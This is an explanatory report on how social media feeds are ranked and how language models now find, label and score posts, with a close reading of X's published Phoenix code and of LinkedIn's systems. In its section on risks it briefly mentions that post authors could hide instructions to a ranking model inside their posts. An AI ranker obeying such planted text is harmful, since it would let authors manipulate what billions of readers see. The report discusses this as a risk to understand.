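# Risks of letting large language models rank what billions of people see

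## How feeds are ranked and where language models come in

A social media feed is a list of posts that software orders separately for each user. Meta reports in *Ranking and Content* that more than two billion people have a personal Facebook feed. Computer scientists call the software a recommender system, a class that also includes the programs that suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. The part that sets the order is the ranker. Since the 2010s, the large platforms have trained their rankers to predict what each user will click, like or reply to. Platforms now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in several roles that are easy to confuse. The model's role affects who decides what a feed promotes and how much of that decision people outside the company can check.

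### The stages of a feed request

When someone opens Facebook, the system first gathers recent posts from that person's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out any that Facebook has flagged for breaking its rules. A lightweight model then cuts these to about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). This cut is needed because the more accurate models are too slow to score every post. LinkedIn, for example, has a few hundred milliseconds to answer each request and receives tens of thousands of requests every second, as Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*.

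For each post on the shortlist, those models estimate how likely the user is to comment on it, share it, watch its video or scroll past. Facebook runs more than 100 such prediction models. Most predict behaviour, but a few predict how the user would answer a survey question, such as whether the post was "worth your time".

The system then has to turn many predictions into one number. The common method is a weighted sum:

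score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

A machine learns the probabilities from past behaviour. People choose the weights, known as signal weights, and a change in them can reorder a feed while every prediction stays the same. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, gives an example from leaked Facebook documents in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like; in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reshare, while another has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare. If a like counts as 1, the 2018 weights give them 0.10 and 0.32, and the second post wins easily. The 2020 weights leave the first at 0.10 and drop the second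 to 0.035. (Facebook's real formula also adjusted for how close the user was to the poster, which this arithmetic ignores.)

After sorting posts by score, platforms adjust the feed. They spread out posts from the same source, because otherwise a user who likes one prolific friend would see little else. Facebook also pushes down posts that its models predict to be problematic, then mixes in recommended posts from strangers, and adds advertisements last.

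### Why engagement became the target

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Companies use it as a proxy for what they want, which is advertising revenue, users who come back and, for some of their staff, healthier public debate. A ranker can't use those goals directly to decide which of two posts to put first at a given moment, but it can use engagement, because users either react or don't react to every post on the screen. Engagement data is also plentiful. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 chose completed views over thumbs-up buttons and surveys as training data because they had orders of magnitude more of them. Ziv Epstein, the lead researcher on a study of X described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), likewise says that companies use engagement because it is easy to measure.

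Replies and clicks don't always mean that a person values a post. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger, or click on it only to find out what it is about. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host notices and refills the bowl, which would have been fine if it had held salad, but the guest was hoping someone would move the chips out of reach.

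One mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. Each item has some probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean happier users, so maximizing engagement serves them well. If *p* is above zero, a longer session may mean either that the content improved or that the user is acting more on impulse, and the platform cannot tell which from session length alone. The model assumes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem would remain even if platforms were not greedy.

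Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between the two on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had selected and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, and asked the users about all of them. The ranker's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan hostility, by 0.24. Users wanted the ranker's selection very slightly more than the newest tweets overall (0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less (0.18). So engagement gave some information about what users valued, and was misleading mainly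 for political tweets.

Users' stated preferences are also an imperfect basis for ranking. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by the users' own ratings, anger and partisanship fell, but largely because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The re-sorting used only about twenty tweets per person, so results might differ with a full-sized pool. People's declared interests also only partly predict what they click. *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an October 2026 audit of news recommendation, compared the declared interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the most-clicked category was among their declared interests, but the match between declared and clicked categories averaged 0.45 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

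Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers screened out people without such a gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is, but they are more useful for learning how people respond to it. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, participants gave high priority to accuracy and diversity but also kept some entertaining posts.

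To replace engagement with something better, a platform has to state what its feed should promote in a form a machine can apply, which researchers call value specification. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) divides this into three steps: naming an outcome, turning it into a metric, and using the metric to adjust the ranking. Facebook took all three steps in early 2021. It asked users which posts were good or bad for the world, trained models on the answers, and demoted posts that scored as bad. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. For other outcomes, even the first step is difficult. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) finds little agreement on how to define well-being.

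### Transformers and language models

Most new rankers and nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called model parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to improve the network's predictions. Transformers differ from other neural networks in how they handle sequences. At each position, a transformer computes how much weight to give other items in the sequence, then uses the weighted mixture to make its prediction.

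Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a word across a vast body of writing, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. The same method can predict things other than words. LinkedIn's new ranker takes up to 1,000 posts that a member has recently seen, each paired with a record of what the member did about it, and predicts what the member will do with the next one. The ranker is built much like a chatbot, but it receives posts and actions as lists of numbers, and nobody could type a request to it.

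### Three roles for a language model

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Where people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-trained ranker | A user's past behaviour and the candidate posts | Predicted actions, or scores learned from them | Which behaviour counts as success, and the signal weights |
| Content-reading model | The content of a post or profile | Labels, scores or embeddings | What the labels mean, and what the ranker does with them |
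| Instruction-following ranker | Written criteria and a set of posts | An order, or a score for each post | The wording, who may write it, and which model applies it |

Describing a ranker as "powered by" a language model is least informative when the ranker is trained on engagement. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* called the design of X's ranker "Grok-powered", after the chatbot made by xAI. X (2026) describes the code more narrowly, as "ported from" the published version of Grok-1 and adapted to predict engagement. Porting code carries over the model's architecture, but not necessarily the parameters that hold what Grok-1 learned about language and any opinions it picked up.

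Netflix has gone further and used a language model to do the ranking itself. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes out a member's viewing history as text, feeds it to an open-source language model retrained on Netflix data, and gets back a score for every title in the catalogue. Engineers decide which parts of the history to keep, which to compress, and which behaviour to reward in training. They give long plays and thumbs-up a lot of weight and leave out very short plays. In a large randomized test against Netflix's existing ranker, the system produced statistically significant gains. Although the input is text and Netflix's stated aim is long-term satisfaction, the model still learns mostly from members' behaviour. The categories blur a little, because Li and colleagues also kept training the model on text, partly so that Netflix could later steer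 recommendations with written prompts.

Content-reading models run before the ranker. Some attach labels, such as a topic or the probability that a post is hate speech. Others produce an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar posts or users close together. *What Matters in LLM-Based Feature Extractor for Recommender?* (2025) sets out the usual method: describe the item in a prompt, take the language model's internal numbers (4,096 of them in one common model), and compress them to a size the ranker can use. LinkedIn does something similar with members' profiles. Hertel and colleagues report that the profile embeddings improved a standard measure of prediction accuracy by more than 2% for members with little behavioural data (fewer than ten recorded actions).

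Someone has to decide how a label affects a post. A platform could respond to the same hate-speech score by removing the post, ranking it lower or leaving it alone. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) make that decision explicit. A language model labels the values a post expresses, and the post is then raised or lowered according to a separate set of weights, which users can set for themselves.

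Instruction-following rankers use criteria written in ordinary language. *Bonsai* (2025) lets people on the social network Bluesky build feeds by describing what they want to see. An operator can also set the criteria through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user's text and that users often never see. Some similar tools fall outside this category because ordinary software does the ranking. In *PILOT* (2025), for example, a language model translates a written request into suggested filters and weights, and the user accepts or rejects each one before the software applies them.

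The computation required has kept instruction-following rankers small so far. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), rating posts with OpenAI's GPT-5 took several minutes, compared with a few hundred milliseconds at LinkedIn. Designers can rate posts in advance, train smaller models to imitate the large one, or use the language model only for re-ranking, which means reordering a shortlist picked by a system that needs less computation. All of these make the approach more practical, but re-ranking leaves a good deal of power with the system that picks the shortlist.

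### The case for the change, and the risks

The best argument for language models in feeds is that they can rank by meaning as well as by reactions. A heated argument and a useful discussion may get the same number of replies, but a model that processes the text may be able to tell them apart, even in a new post that nobody has reacted to yet. Language models could also make stated preferences easier to use. These have long been hard to rely on because, as Kim and colleagues note, no platform can ask people about every item they see. A language model can take one sentence about what someone wants and apply it to thousands of posts, and *Compass* (2026) notes that this lets people express finer wishes than sliders and topic menus allow. A platform could also specify shared goals, such as favouring posts that win approval across political divides.

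Newest-first feeds are a poor alternative to ranking for a large platform. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Since large platforms will use some ranking system, the risks of ranking with language models should be compared with those of the engagement-trained systems already in place.

One risk is that a badly chosen goal affects everyone at once, and the results then feed back into training. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that such loops magnify small early differences. She cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated unknown songs that the site sorted by earlier downloads. Popularity was concentrated in a few songs, different songs did well in otherwise identical groups, and quality predicted success poorly. Lerman's wider claim that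 the same mechanism drives polarization and poor mental health is much less settled than the song result.

Political tilt is a separate worry, and it depends heavily on the language model's role in ranking. A language model may have absorbed political leanings from its training, and these can affect the feed if it labels or orders political posts. A ranker that shares only an architecture with a chatbot doesn't inherit those leanings, though it can still learn a tilt from its users' behaviour. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat some of their users' judgments about tweets and got broadly similar results, which is mildly reassuring for that task, but they warned that such models have their own biases.

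Outsiders already have limited knowledge of how feeds are ranked. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, Narayanan observed for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the release lacked the trained models, the data and most of the training code for detecting rule-breaking posts. The signal weights weren't in the code either, so Twitter had to publish them separately. Written instructions to a language model would be far easier to read than a table of weights, provided the operator publishes them. But how the model interprets a word like "divisive" would still depend on parameters that nobody can understand by reading them.

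Some authors will manipulate any ranking rule they can guess. After Facebook gave comments a high weight, posts that provoked comments stood to rank higher, and a former social media producer for Fox News has described posting divisive material for that purpose. If a language model helps rank posts, authors can also write for the model by imitating the tone it ranks highly or by hiding instructions to it in their posts.

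Control is also concentrated, since whoever sets the criteria can change them for everyone, and readers may not notice. In a simulation by Narayanan, cutting the chance that users would see a post by 10% barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures are specific to the simulation, but they illustrate how a modest, invisible demotion can have a large effect. Twitter's 2023 code instead promoted paying subscribers, multiplying their tweets' scores by two to four. The owner of an instruction-following ranker could make a comparable change by editing a sentence in its instructions.

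## X's For You feed and its published code

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that orders its For You feed, so outsiders can trace how the system handles a post in unusual detail. For You is the first thing users see when they open the app. It mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from accounts they don't, which a separate Following tab leaves out. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, the average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, so a modest change in a post's rank can determine whether that user sees it.

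### Four releases of code

Twitter first released ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. It posted the code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and explained that a program called Home Mixer collected candidate tweets, which a machine-learning model then scored. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who dismissed the release as a "political declaration". Sol Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, saw no sign that the code was fake but described it as highly redacted. CSMaP, the New York University research centre where he worked, called the release "transparency theater", partly because Musk was also restricting the data access that outside researchers relied on.

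Musk had pledged to keep the public code up to date, but X has since replaced the system that code described. Musk says the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025, and in January 2026 X published code for the new version, which is built around a model called Phoenix. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, describes this code as readable but not runnable. It came without model parameters, and its scripts for finding posts were not connected to its scripts for ranking them.

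On 15 May X added a script that runs both stages and a small trained version of Phoenix, a download of about 3 gigabytes. Anyone with a suitable computer could now rank posts with it, though the result need not resemble the real feed. YouMind's *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control* describes a test in which a creator scored 537,000 sports posts with the public model and compared its ordering with a real For You feed. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of posts in the same order, −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The result was −0.10, about as good as guessing. The creator had to use demonstration weights that made a like worth twice as much as a reply, and X's real weights turned out to favour replies heavily. The test therefore shows how little an outsider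 could predict from the May release, but not that Phoenix matters little in production.

X made by far its largest release on 13 August 2026, when it published the signal weights it was using, the code that filters posts, and the code that trains and runs the full Phoenix model. Slashdot, citing a TechCrunch interview with X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, reported that the new codebase was 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. Coleman said people could run the ranker outside the company, but they can't run it exactly as X does because X did not release the production model's parameters. X instead supplied made-up data and scaled-down configurations for experiments, according to Antipov's report for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

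### How Phoenix finds and scores posts

When a user opens For You, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix finds posts from other accounts using two-tower retrieval. One neural network, or "tower", turns the user's features and engagement history into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into an embedding of the same length. The system multiplies the user's embedding by each post's, number by number, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

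Suppose the embeddings had only two numbers each. A user at (0.9, 0.1) would match a post at (0.8, 0.2) with a total of 0.74, and a post at (0.1, 0.9) with a total of 0.18. The public model uses 256 numbers, and training determines their meanings. Computers can do this arithmetic quickly enough to search millions of posts, but a post that matches poorly at this stage never reaches the more careful model.

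Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. The remaining posts go to Phoenix's ranking model, the transformer whose code X ported from Grok-1. The model uses the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to estimate the probability of each action the user might take on each post. In May X listed 15 such actions, from liking a post to reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent, AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend on the post.

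X lets the transformer compare each candidate post with the user's history but not with the other candidates. Because of this restriction, called candidate isolation, a post gets the same score whichever posts are scored alongside it, so X can store and reuse scores. After a fresh request, X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which is why refreshing the app too soon often brings back much the same feed. A drawback is that Phoenix can't account for ten posts in a row being about the same quarrel, so any variety has to come from steps after the scoring.

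Phoenix is a ranker trained on engagement, and it doesn't take written instructions such as "show less outrage". According to *x-algo*, an independent teardown of the May code, the ranker doesn't process the wording of a post and instead uses engagement history and embeddings that it looks up by scrambled ID numbers. To get less outrage, X would have to change a signal weight, train the model on different data, or add a rule outside the model.

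X's For You feed has many rules set by people. X wrote in May that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", but that statement concerns the inputs Phoenix uses to estimate relevance. People at X still decide how much a reply counts compared with a like, and the August release includes those decisions as a list of numbers.

### A worked example

The formula is the usual weighted sum. The table applies five of X's August weights to two posts, using probabilities invented for illustration. Post A is a pleasant photograph that the viewer has a 5% chance of liking. Post B is a provocative opinion that the viewer is less likely to like but six times as likely to reply to.

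| Predicted action | Signal weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.02 | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.012 | 0.0600 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 | 0.00002 | −0.0047 |
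| **Score** | | | **0.021** | | **0.054** |

Post B scores much higher, even though the viewer is less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. Nearly all of its lead comes from replies, and the formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight.

The "not interested" button can hold back posts like this. If the chance that the viewer would press it on Post B rose from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 800, the two posts would tie. Provocative posts rank higher under these weights when people argue with them but rarely press the button, so their advantage isn't guaranteed. But someone typing a furious reply may well not think to press the button.

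X then adjusts the summed score in several ways. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score, which would cut Post B to about 0.040 if the viewer didn't follow its author, still well ahead of Post A. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the same cut applies to replies and reposts by accounts the viewer does follow, so only those accounts' original posts are exempt. When one author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5% and the one after that about 44%, with a floor of 25%. If the negative predictions for a post outweigh the positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below every other post.

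X can also help little-known authors by lifting one post at a time to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. A further step spreads out similar posts. X then selects 50 posts, runs final checks on them and shows 35, using the extra 15 to replace any that the checks remove. The advertising system may reorder the 35 again to keep adverts away from posts that advertisers might object to.

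### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and soon after the August release people claimed that a single report cancels out 468 likes. Antipov reports that X's developers added an explanation to the code on 14 August to correct this. The formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

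If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012. If reports had the same size weight as likes, the possible report would make practically no difference to the score.

According to the developers' comments, a report mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave like the person reporting, and it counts toward ranking only if that person came across the post in the home feed. A group that tries to bury a post by opening it from a link in a chat and reporting it together should therefore have little effect on its score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula, so the formula alone doesn't show that the tactic is useless.

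### How X changes the ranking

The most thoroughly documented change came in July 2026, when X began boosting posts from a user's mutuals, the accounts that follow the user and are followed back. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, thought this should hardly have been necessary. A day later, X introduced a similar boost for replies from people the user follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

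The August code shows exactly what the boost to mutuals' posts does. For an original post by a mutual follow, X raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20. If Posts A and B came from mutual follows, Post A would gain 0.03 and reach about 0.051, while Post B would gain 0.18 and reach about 0.234. The boost is larger for friends you are likely to answer, so it helps an argumentative friend far more than a quiet one. Outsiders could not have learned this from the announcement alone.

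In October Musk announced another change, this time to the feed's predictions. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two developments, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes as better prediction of how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. X did not explain when the models would reach users or how much their predictions would count relative to likes and replies.

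In August, X's formula already gave each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, but it gave no weight to a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the user would linger. At that weight, about eight more seconds of predicted viewing would raise Post A's score to Post B's, although the model may rescale its predictions in ways that change this figure. Better predictions of viewing time could thus reorder many feeds without any change to the published weights. It is uncertain whether people would like the result better, since viewing time is still a measure of engagement.

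The weights have also changed. Between August and early December, the weight on "not interested" reportedly went from −43.2 to −55.72, in several small steps, and the weight on a like reportedly rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore shrank relative to likes, from about 86 likes to about 79, but grew relative to replies, assuming their weight was still 5. A single weight means little without the others, so anyone who wants to follow X's choices has to compare the whole list each time.

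### Where Grok reads the posts

X does use Grok models to process what posts say, in a separate service called Grox. Grox is a content-reading model and doesn't rank posts itself. When X released part of Grox in May, X listed spam detection, sorting posts into categories and enforcing X's rules among its tasks.

Labels take effect mainly through a visibility system that is separate from the ranking formula. This system can allow a post, hide it behind a warning, or drop it. X's labels include ones for spam, malicious links, sexual and violent images, hate speech, impersonation, and breaches of its rules on elections and civic life. A label named "for emergency use only" puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed.

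The rules are much stricter for posts shown to people who don't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that no longer apply once a viewer follows the author. The reasoning is that a spam detector tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and hiding those from strangers does less harm than hiding them from followers, who asked to see them. Antipov points out that this would explain a familiar complaint on X, that an author's regular readers keep responding but new readers suddenly stop arriving.

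Grok's labels may now affect the ranking formula too. In November X reportedly added labels that Grok assigns to posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post labeled as reply bait earns no points for its predicted replies. In the example, this label would take 0.06 off Post B's score, leaving it slightly below zero, so Post A would win easily. By early December the code reportedly checked these labels for the top 200 candidates in each request, but the last switch needed for them to affect scores was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the penalty was active.

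If it is, the design is a reasonable answer to the weakness in the worked example. X could keep rewarding conversation without rewarding posts that merely provoke it. The design would also make Grok's judgment decisive for some posts. Whether "What do you all think?" counts as bait or as an honest question would depend on Grok's instructions and how it interprets them. The published code shows that the reply-bait label cancels any points a post would get for predicted replies. But the prompts for Grox, which are separate from those for Grok's public chatbot, appear to be missing, so readers can't see what earns a post the label.

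### What readers of the code can and cannot check

In January, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new code is less transparent than it looks, because any bias has moved out of readable rules and into the trained model. Phoenix learns which posts attract reactions, and Wiedemann says populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions through emotional and insulting posts. Musk would then not need to order programmers to favour one side, because a model that has learned that anger holds people's attention would do so anyway.

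The objection is right that nobody can find a learned preference by reading the program that trained it. Only measurements of real feeds can settle its claim about who benefits politically, and researchers have run political audits of X for that purpose.

In January the signal weights were missing, along with the training data and the final model. The weights became public in August, which weakened the objection in one respect, because it is now easier to see how a learned pattern affects ranking. If one side's posts do draw more angry replies, Phoenix will predict those replies, and the weight of 5 will turn those predictions into reach. X could lower that weight, and critics can now ask why it hasn't.

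Explicit rules are also hard to hide in the published parts of the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations, with the relevant Brazilian law quoted beside it. A rule favouring a named politician would be just as easy to spot. If there were no such rule in the published files, Phoenix could still have learned to favour that politician.

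The production model's parameters and training data are still unavailable, and there are decent reasons to withhold them. The training data records what individual people did on X, and Leibniz-HBI considers it unsurprising that the company keeps such sensitive material private. SpaceXAI, the Musk company that publishes the code, invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with the release. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) warns that releasing the running model alone could create a risk of fraud. With a full copy, a spammer could privately test thousands of versions of a post and publish only the one that scored best.

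Even a complete copy would leave out the results of X's own experiments. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point about the boost that the 2023 code gave to paying subscribers. Doubling a tweet's score could increase its reach by more or less than a factor of two, because a higher score brings more viewers, whose reactions change the tweet's later scores. Only X could know the actual effect, and only if it had run a randomized test. The same is true of today's 0.75 multiplier and mutual-follow bonus.

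Publishing the code also has a drawback, because the people with the strongest reason to study a ranking formula are those who want their posts to rank higher. The project behind *x-algo* turned its findings into a "growth toolkit" that helps creators write posts for the algorithm. Once people know that a copied link has a weight of 20, some authors will ask their readers to copy links, which makes a copied link weaker evidence that anyone valued the post. X can respond by changing the weight or by having Grok label such requests as bait, but relying on Grok would move part of the decision from a public number to a judgment that nobody outside X can inspect.

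### Under the Hood and the promised verification

Along with the August code, X began testing Under the Hood, a tool for users who suspect that X is secretly limiting their reach, known as shadowbanning (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*). Participants can download a file of summary statistics on labels from the past month that may have restricted their account or posts. The pilot covers a random group of accounts at least a year old. Users must also have posted at least ten times in the past month, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub* on the German site ComputerBase. Coleman suggested that people give a chatbot the file and X's source code and ask what was affecting their posts, Social Media Today reported.

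This file is more useful to an ordinary user than thousands of pages of code because it concerns that user's own posts. But it covers labels, not scores. A user whose posts carry no restrictive label may still reach few people because Phoenix predicts few replies, and the file would not show why. It also comes from X, so the user has to trust that it is complete.

The same difficulty affects the code as a whole, because a company could publish one program and run another without readers being able to tell. Musk appeared to accept this on 15 July, when he promised to publish all of X's code, "with no exceptions", after a security review. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reports that the plan included inviting third parties to check that the public code matches what runs on X's servers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk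 says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of such a check. Some researchers, whom X did not name, saw the code before the August release, and Tang helped prepare it, but neither fact establishes what X's servers are running. No evidence has emerged that the published code is false. The weights have changed repeatedly since August, as one would expect if X were copying them from a live system, but this is far from proof.

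Tang describes how a real check could work, in a proposal written mainly for AI companies that release new models. The operator would publish a hash of each version it runs, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Tests of the system would run inside secure hardware that keeps a complete record nobody can alter. The operator would also deposit an exact copy of the system, to be opened later under conditions fixed in advance, so that anyone could confirm that the hash and the test records were genuine. Until then, a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, could show that a particular model had produced a particular output without revealing the model's parameters.

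Such a scheme would suit X fairly well, because the company could keep the parameters from spammers while still committing itself to a specific system. However, reviewers would have to keep repeating their checks, because X adjusts its weights every few weeks and runs several versions of the ranker at once, giving some groups of users different settings as part of experiments. Confirming one version in August would show very little about the feed that most people saw in December.

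## Language models inside the feeds of LinkedIn, Meta and other large platforms

LinkedIn and Meta also use language models in their feeds, mainly to find and label posts. At both companies, models trained on engagement still do most of the final ordering. Instagram alone has 2 billion daily users, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). LinkedIn has 1.3 billion members, according to Tim Jurka, a vice-president of engineering there, in an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026). The LinkedIn figure includes members who rarely visit.

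### How LinkedIn finds posts from strangers

A LinkedIn feed mixes posts from a member's network with suggestions from outside it. LinkedIn used to find the suggestions through several separate systems. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) lists them, including one that looked for posts trending in the member's region and another that looked for posts similar members had liked. LinkedIn has since merged these systems into one built on a language model.

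*Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn uses a language model to find posts for a member's feed. Software writes out each post as text, including the author's job and some measure of the post's popularity. It also writes out each member's profile, along with posts the member has reacted to. A small version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, then turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. The system retrieves the posts whose embeddings are most similar to the member's.

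The measure of similarity is the cosine. It is the same sum of products that X uses to match posts with users, divided by the lengths of the two embeddings. If you picture each embedding as an arrow, the cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose again that embeddings had only two numbers. An electrical engineer joins LinkedIn with a profile that mentions power grids, and the model places the profile at (12, 5). It places a new post about small nuclear reactors at (4, 3) and another post, with interview tips, at (0, 5). The arrows to these points have lengths of 13, 5 and 5.

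- Reactor post: (12 × 4 + 5 × 3) / (13 × 5) = 63/65, or about 0.97
- Interview tips: (12 × 0 + 5 × 5) / (13 × 5) = 25/65, or about 0.38

The reactor post ranks highest, although nobody has reacted to it and the engineer has never mentioned reactors. Llama connects reactors with grids because the two often appear together in the text Meta trained it on. A system that learned about posts only from people's reactions would have no information about this one yet. LinkedIn adds new posts to its index within a minute and updates their embeddings within half an hour of new reactions.

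LinkedIn trained Llama further on 5 million pairs of members and posts, moving a member's embedding closer to posts the member had reacted to and away from posts the member had ignored. The engineers then checked how many of the final ranker's top choices the model also put in its own top ten. Choosing at random found 7% of them, Llama without the extra training found 24%, and the trained version found 42%. This test treats a suggestion as good if the ranker, which was trained on engagement, would also have chosen it, so a post that members would value but seldom react to counts as a mistake.

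Popularity was hard to convey in text. The model treated a phrase like "views:12345" as an arbitrary string, so its similarity scores had almost no relation to how popular posts were (a correlation of −0.004). The final ranker relies heavily on popularity, so the engineers added rates between 1 and 100%. The correlation rose to 0.12, and the model found 18% of the ranker's choices, up from 16%. PPC Land describes the change in correlation as a 30-fold improvement, but the correlation is still weak. The same experiment also cut every post to its first 60 tokens, or word fragments, so the new format may not account for all of the improvement. Still, LinkedIn took a model that matched posts by meaning and deliberately made it more sensitive to popularity.

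In a live test, 0.2% more members interacted with the feed each day under the new system than under the older ones, and revenue was 0.8% higher. Among members with few connections, interactions rose by 1.17%. The gains are modest, and it makes sense that they were larger for members whose own networks give them little to read.

### Profile Relevance

On 9 November 2026 LinkedIn described another system for suggesting posts from outside a member's network, called Profile Relevance. It condenses a member's profile and posting history into a prompt and uses embeddings from a language model to match the member with posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, quotes a LinkedIn engineer's list of the matching criteria: topic, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education. The list is closer to a written definition of relevance than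 to a prediction of what the member will click.

Profile Relevance doesn't fully use the advantage in the reactor example, though. It recommends a post only if a member unconnected to the author has already liked, commented on or shared it, according to Makhana Mornings' *LinkedIn’s AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026). This precaution is sensible because a post can fit someone's profile and still be dull. But an author whose posts circulate only among connections has to get that first outside reaction some other way.

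Suggestions are also the smaller part of the feed. Posts from members' networks make up over 70% of what people see on LinkedIn, according to *Connected Content Retriever* (Renyi Tang, 2026). LinkedIn recently made the model that shortlists these posts 50 times larger. Members then spent 2.5% more time on content, which Tang calls significantly more than LinkedIn's feed experiments typically achieve. The model relies largely on records of who interacts with whom.

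### The ranker that worked from text

LinkedIn has also tried using a language model to do the ranking itself. *360Brew* (2025) presented a research model with 150 billion parameters that received written descriptions of a task, a member's behaviour and the member's connections. It handled more than 30 prediction tasks from across the site, each of which normally had its own model that a team had maintained for years. On past data, 360Brew matched or outperformed the existing systems. Such offline tests measure how well a model predicts past behaviour in a feed that another model arranged.

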